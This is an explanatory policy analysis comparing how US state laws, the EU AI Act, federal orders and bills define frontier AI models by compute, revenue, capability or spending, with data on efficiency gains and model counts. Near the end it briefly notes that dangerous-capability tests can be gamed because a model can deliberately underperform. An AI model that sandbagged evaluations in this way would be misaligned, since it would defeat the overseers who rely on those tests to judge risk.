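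A compute threshold can also leave nobody responsible for a model when two companies each do part of the training. In the earlier example, one company released an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another added 2 × 10^25. The result seems to be a frontier model under SB 53, because the law counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition. On the most natural reading, neither company qualifies, so the model would be covered but nobody would owe any duties for it. A court might instead count the original compute toward the second company's total. In the EU, the first company's training run alone would be well above the threshold.

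### Why the company's revenue matters

The states wanted to avoid imposing expensive duties on companies that could not afford them. In its findings, the California legislature describes the aim as learning about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". SB 53 also instructs officials who review the definition of a large frontier developer to keep it aimed at "well-resourced" developers.

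A compute threshold alone exempts fewer developers as computing gets cheaper. Adding a minimum training cost can help, and both SB 1047 and New York's original law had one. New York's applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the switch to a revenue threshold as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties.

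Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run. Accountants already calculate revenue, while a company can argue about whether failed runs or staff time count toward a model's cost. Revenue also better indicates whether a company can afford a compliance department year after year.

The revenue test is a poor guide to danger. Two companies with identical models can have different duties because one has more revenue. The test counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from its models. A supermarket chain with more than $500 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would count as a large frontier developer even if the model brought in no money. The Daily Herald described the Illinois law as covering models that generate more than $500 million, but the threshold applies to the company's revenue.

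A bigger gap is that a laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it on a model trained with well over 10^26 operations, and still have only the basic duties because it had no revenue. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that first passed $500 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

The penalty sections of all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers, so even the basic duties are hard to enforce against smaller ones. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty from it under these statutes. California's whistleblower rules are an exception, because an employee can sue.

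Under the affiliate rule, the revenue of companies under common control is added together, so a large technology company cannot avoid the test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. The revenue of an investor with a large minority stake but no control would not count.

### Federal orders and bills since 2025

Trump's administration at first concentrated on removing rules for AI developers. In December 2025, the president issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

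The approach changed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how quickly a model could find weaknesses in computer networks. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the worry in Washington, according to Defense One (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It introduces the term "covered frontier model" and gives it a definition unlike that of any earlier law:

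1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, sets the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

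Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the definition.

This is a capability threshold set by a government, and it doesn't depend on training compute, so a small model could qualify if it was good enough at hacking and a very large one might not. Because the threshold covers only hacking, a model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Secrecy also prevents a developer from working out for itself whether its model qualifies. That would be a serious flaw in a law with penalties, which people need to be able to understand in advance. It does less harm in a voluntary scheme, and secrecy makes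 it harder for developers to train models specifically for the tests.

In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill again uses a compute threshold. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a blog post from a policy-tracking company, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and officials could adjust it by regulation. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks much like those in the state laws. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers, and the Commerce Department would license these verifiers rather than the models.

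Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". A test based on research spending would count a start-up that spends billions on developing AI as large even if it had no revenue.

The bill would also let the federal government issue emergency orders restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has claimed. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability for wilful violations. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. In exchange for federal oversight, states would lose the power to impose new substantive obligations on developers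 over catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that follows the November elections.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023 but focuses more on how companies supervise themselves and less on which models are covered.

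### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue and no affiliates trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants to sell access to the model in Europe and all three states.

The model was trained with five times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet every duty for models with systemic risk. It could be fined up to €15 million, because that fixed amount is higher than 3 per cent of its $200 million revenue, which is $6 million. If the model performs well below the current leaders, the company's best option is to submit benchmark results with its notification and argue that the model is an exception.

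The same company has no obligations under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its model used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model, so the revenue test would not apply even if the company earned $200 billion.

If the company improves the model with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer in all three states. It must publish the basic report for the new version and report critical safety incidents, but it needs no framework or audit, and the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty if it fails to comply. If a company with $1 billion in revenue then buys it, their revenues are counted together and the heavier duties apply. It would also have to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois once those laws are in force.

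Biden's order would have required a report on the original model only if its training data were mainly biological sequences, in which case its compute would have been 500 times the lower threshold for such models. Under Trump's 2026 order, neither compute nor revenue matters. The NSA could decide that the model is good enough at hacking to be a covered frontier model, but the company could still decline to give the government early access.

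## Does a compute threshold still pick out the most capable models?

A compute threshold still picks out the most capable models, but only roughly, and less well than in 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed GPT-5, which was the state of the art when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and even 10^25 would miss some of the best open models of early 2026. Developers now need much less compute for the same ability, partly because of methods that add little to the compute counted toward a threshold. Comparing models' performance directly would avoid this problem, but it requires a finished model.

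### Less compute for the same ability

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, a level that initially takes C operations will take C / g^t after t years. At g = 3, a level that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in mid-2023 would take 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, in mid-2026. At g = 6, it would take about 5 × 10^23.

Nobody knows the real rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 overview by Anson Ho, collects estimates from two studies by Ho and colleagues, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Scher, and adds Ho's own guess. The last column of the table applies each rate to the same example.

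| Estimate | Yearly saving | Range | Compute needed in mid-2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Scher's guess, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1 × 10^22 |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within the Llama and Qwen families and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. Over three years, that rate would reduce a requirement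 of 10^26 operations to about 5 × 10^20, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model. It is therefore very unlikely that the rate stayed that high for the whole period.

The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Researchers need to know each model's training compute, ability and release date, but companies often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to measure ability for long. With only a few models at each level of ability, a trend line can give absurd results, and one implied a 30,000-fold yearly saving. Ho also doubts the usual explanation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly saving would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, although their designs are fairly similar. He suspects much of the gain came from better training data.

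Some of the efficiency gain may also depend on the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, a modern network design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny, and nobody has repeated the comparison near the frontier. But if the pattern holds, no single yearly rate of improvement is right for models of every size, which would complicate the white paper's idea of lowering the threshold by formula.

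Comparing actual models leads to the same conclusion and doesn't require a yearly rate. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives the ECI and Epoch's estimate of training compute for six models.

| Model | Version released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
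| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the only model compared here that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same six months later with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Three models that easily outscore GPT-4 are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 exceeds. The compute figure for Grok 4 could be well off, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below 10^26.

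### Training after pre-training

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training, so pre-training accounted for nearly all training compute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning, which led to "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the saving depends on the benchmark.

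This is probably why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. Epoch's researchers think that OpenAI got better returns from extra training on a smaller model, and that competition didn't allow the time and experiments needed to do the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

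GPT-5 fit a broader pattern. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Most would therefore have fallen short of the threshold that California later adopted. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, but those runs often did not produce the best models.

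California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer can't get under the threshold of 10^26 FLOP just by moving compute to a later stage. But a model can still fall below it if pre-training needs less compute. Suppose a model would once have needed 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 afterwards. If pre-training now takes a tenth as much, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a ninth of the threshold.

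The dip in compute may have been temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers are increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would soon make up much of the total compute, and further gains would again require much larger training runs. The researchers therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. If they were right, the leading models are moving back above 10^26, and the threshold now fails mainly by missing the models just behind them.

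### Computation during use

People can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to produce answers usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute, within certain limits. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then do some of the work of one trained with 10^26 if it used that much more compute for each answer.

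Neither Biden's executive order nor the EU's AI Act counted this computation, and SB 53 counts only training and later modifications. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider it. It is hard to see how a law could add it to the total, because the amount depends on the user and can change from one question to the next. A regulator could more easily require a developer to test its model with a generous allowance of computation, but that wouldn't help the regulator decide which models to test.

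### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Developers normally count only the compute used to train the small model.

The AI Act's introductory text counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this can be a small fraction of the compute used to train the model that generates it. A model with 500 billion parameters performs about 10^12 operations to generate one token, at two operations per parameter, so a trillion tokens of training text would take about 10^24 FLOP. If that model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the developer of a small model trained on the text would add only 1% of that to its own count.

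Counting all the compute that went into the larger model would make the threshold too broad. A student could then create a frontier model under the law by training a tiny model on a leading chatbot's answers, much as the Stanford team did for less than $600. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise in which regulators assume that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^26.

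How much distillation matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up with an existing model, so it matters little if the rule is meant to find the single most capable model. It matters much more if the rule is meant to find every model with a dangerous ability, because a copy trained with little compute may have that ability too.

### How many models are above each threshold

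In December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, experts thought only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. A year later, Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above that threshold in Epoch AI's database, and none above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. The list includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also Aramco's Metabrain, Inflection-2 and several video generators.

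Only two models, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Epoch rated nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the researchers tested it on models whose compute they knew. These benchmark-based estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts ability, since they assume that it does. Epoch thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out that they were above it.

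Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many notable models would be above 10^26. It counted each base model once, however many versions the developer made from it.

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in larger training runs levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and more developers compete | about 80 | 528 |

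Even under the lowest forecast for 2030, a regulator would have far more models to examine than there were at the frontier in 2023. The researchers concluded that governments would have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds. Higher thresholds would miss even more of the capable models that are trained with less compute.

There seems to be no later public count to compare with the forecast. Companies rarely disclose the compute used to train closed models (those whose weights they keep private), and the table Epoch published in May 2026 gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A law can still work without public figures, because each developer knows how much compute it used. But if a company wrongly decided its model was below the threshold, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

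### Hooker's criticism and the case for a crude filter

Sara Hooker predicted much of this in her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that compute indicates risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her as writing that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued that a threshold gives developers a reason to get a model under it without making the model any less dangerous.

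Pistillo and Villalobos find such criticism reasonable, but they would keep the threshold and change how compute is counted. They propose including fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because in the evidence they reviewed, fine-tuning with 14.4% of that compute improved performance by about 2%, a statistically significant gain. They would also adjust for "model expansion", in which a developer builds a larger network from a smaller trained one and saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

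Each correction makes the compute figure a better guide to ability but harder to use as a legal rule, because someone has to estimate how much compute a technique saved. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the current estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose. A company could argue that distillation had cut its compute use by a factor of three, while the regulator assumed a factor of ten. The corrected figure is close to effective compute, which Heim and Koessler thought regulators would struggle to calculate.

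Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter that is easy to apply, and argue that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. They would also leave compute out of most AI rules. For example, a hiring system of any size can discriminate, so rules against discrimination should depend on how people use the system. In 2024, months before reasoning models arrived, they conceded that pre-training might one day matter less, but expected any such change to be gradual.

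Their defence is still a good one for a low threshold, which is less likely to miss a dangerous model. The state laws combine fairly light duties with a high threshold, so they keep the burden small but miss more models. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would include all six models in the ECI table. It would also include many that nobody worries about, and it would soon have to be lowered again as methods improved. According to Epoch, a threshold of 10^23 would have covered at least 324 models by May 2025.

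### Definitions based on a year's progress

The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 definition required a model to be better than every existing one, which no released model can be, since it is itself an existing model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later version. A general-purpose model now qualifies if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

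GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, so it had to beat the models already available in August 2024, which it did easily. A better model from a competitor only counts against it after a year. On Epoch's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 on 18 November 2025, so GPT-5 would stop being a frontier model on 18 November 2026 at the latest.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar definition for deciding which companies need independent audits. Theirs covers general-purpose AI that is "no more than a year behind" the best, as measured by many different benchmarks. The main difference is that it includes systems as well as models, so a product that gets better results from an ordinary model through good software and tools could qualify.

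Both definitions keep up with the technology without amendment, and they apply whether an ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation. But a developer can't apply either until it has a model to test. The choice of benchmarks also matters as much as it did in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

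Brundage and colleagues point out another problem: the category shrinks when progress slows. If the best score rises by 12 points in a year, a model 10 points behind the leader is less than a year behind and counts as part of the category. If the best score rises by only 4 points a year, the same gap puts the model two and a half years behind and outside the category, though it is no less capable or dangerous.

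These definitions are moderately hard to evade. A company could make its model do badly on the tests, but poor published scores would put off customers. That deterrent disappears if the company uses the model only internally.

### Testing for danger, or regulating the company

A model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would not cover such a model, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers. Capability tests are the most direct way to find these models, but they too can only be run on a finished model. They are also the easiest kind of test to game, since a developer loses no sales if its model does badly at designing a toxin.

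Under another approach, entity-based regulation, a law identifies developers by something like their research spending and imposes duties that cover everything they build, including models they never release. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for auditing whole companies, arguing that risk comes from how a company's models, hardware and management interact, and that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

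OpenAI's spending in 2025 shows one advantage of basing a threshold on spending rather than on a single training run. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so by that measure OpenAI could have appeared to be moving away from the frontier. But Epoch estimates, from projections reported in the press, that the company's spending on computing for research and training grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Another advantage is that a company knows its budget before it trains a model.

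A developer can reach a dangerous ability at low cost by learning from others, so a spending test might leave out a small laboratory that distilled a leading model. It would also cover a big spender whose models were mediocre. Companies could argue about which costs count as AI research, and legislators would have to update the spending threshold as prices changed.

### Combining the tests

Adding a second test to a compute threshold narrows a law's coverage if both tests must be met, and widens it if either is enough. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This spares small companies, but still leaves out any model below the compute threshold. The EU's approach is closer to the "either" kind, since the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

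California considered a more direct solution. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill dropped this test. The test would have kept the threshold tied to a fixed level of ability, so the law would have applied to smaller and smaller training runs as methods improved. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and such predictions are unreliable.

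The table compares the options, on the assumption that someone enforces each one competently.

| Test | Usable before training? | Hard to game? | Stays current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly, apart from distillation and similar methods | No, unless officials change the number |
| Performance within a year of the best | No | Fairly for public models, less so for internal ones | Yes, with new benchmarks |
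| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | No, because a model can underperform | Yes, with new tests |
| Company's research spending | Yes | Fairly, though companies can dispute what counts | Only if officials adjust the amount |
| Compute or capability, whichever applies first | Partly | More than either test alone | More than compute alone |

The two tests that can be applied before training measure what goes into a model, and both need regular adjustment. Brundage and colleagues accept that such proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws use them. They recommend including a way to change any threshold and letting knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt models or companies that it covers unnecessarily.

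### An open model just behind the leaders

The tests give different results for models such as Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model in the ECI table, which anyone can download. Its estimated training compute of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP is about 6% of the threshold in the American state laws, so it isn't a frontier model in California. It is also about 40% below the EU's threshold, so the strictest EU rules would apply only if the Commission designated it.

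Kimi K2.5 was a frontier model under either year-based definition when it came out in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored slightly higher less than six months earlier, so Kimi K2.5 was about half a year behind. Epoch found in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The leading open models would qualify under a twelve-month limit on any of these figures. Under a six-month limit, whether they qualified would depend on which benchmarks the regulator trusted.

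A model a few months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A compute threshold could miss a model like this from the start, while a year-based definition would include it at first and drop it later.

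That later date could be a bad time to stop paying attention to a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any ability that appears at the frontier will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A model could therefore leave the category just as people become able to run an equally capable one on a home computer.
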